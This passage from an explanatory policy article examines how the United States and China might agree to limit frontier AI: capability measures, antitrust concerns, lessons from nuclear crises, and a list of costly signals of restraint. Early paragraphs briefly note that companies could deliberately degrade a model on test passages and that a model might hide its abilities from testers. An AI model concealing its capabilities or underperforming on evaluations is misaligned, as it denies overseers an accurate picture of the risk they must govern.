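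Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought companies could easily game the measure, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can, for example, make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company could also deliberately make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages.

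Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are good. Human performance is also a strange starting point for this measure. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models predicted text better than people, although those models could do very little of people's work.

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help, would more directly measure what governments fear. But a model might hide its abilities, and testers may not know how to bring them out. An agreement should therefore use several measures and treat a high score on any of them as a reason for closer inspection.

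A private agreement between rivals to hold back products might also be an illegal cartel under American competition law, so the companies would probably want their government's approval. Chinese companies would have to join too, or governments would have to make the limits binding.

Voluntary restraint by one company has achieved little so far. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

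### Does agreement need a crisis?

Nuclear history offers some support for Chatham House's view that rapid progress may need a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in October 1962, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others.

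Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without waiting for a biological disaster. A crisis can make rivals race harder, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. It can also lead to a slow and incomplete agreement, such as the Pandemic Agreement, which came more than five years after Covid-19 appeared and did not include the United States.

In the two-country game, a serious AI accident might persuade both governments that the risk was 12% instead of 4%. Restraint would then become possible, but each government would still need to be at least 50% sure that the other would restrain itself too. If the accident looked like a Chinese attack, American officials might become both more worried about AI and less willing to trust China.

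Chatham House is probably right about strict limits, which would require major sacrifices from both countries, but it is less convincing about smaller steps. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda before the September summit, and the two leaders agreed on an incident channel without waiting for a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

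Governments can also draft rules before a crisis. They agreed on the nuclear accident convention so quickly in part because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject in 1985.

### Signs that restraint is becoming possible

Further announcements would reveal little, because a country that intended to race could make them too. These steps would be better evidence, roughly in order of how much they would cost:

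1. Both governments publish the same text saying which incidents they will report and which office will answer.
2. One of them reports an embarrassing accident of its own before outsiders discover it.
3. Experts from both countries run the same safety tests on an American and a Chinese model and share the results.
4. Each government tells the other before one of its companies starts a training run above an agreed size.
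5. Each lets the other's inspectors check the chips in one of its data centres.
6. Each stops a model that its own company wants to release because the model has failed an agreed test.

The first three steps would make accidents less likely to cause a conflict and could bring the two countries closer to agreement about the danger. The fourth and fifth would give each country more reason to believe the other was restraining itself. Only the sixth would show that both governments were willing to give up something valuable.

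Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could realistically aim to agree there on what counts as a reportable incident, since that would not require either country to slow down. If they cannot agree on that, they are unlikely to agree soon on a limit for their best models.
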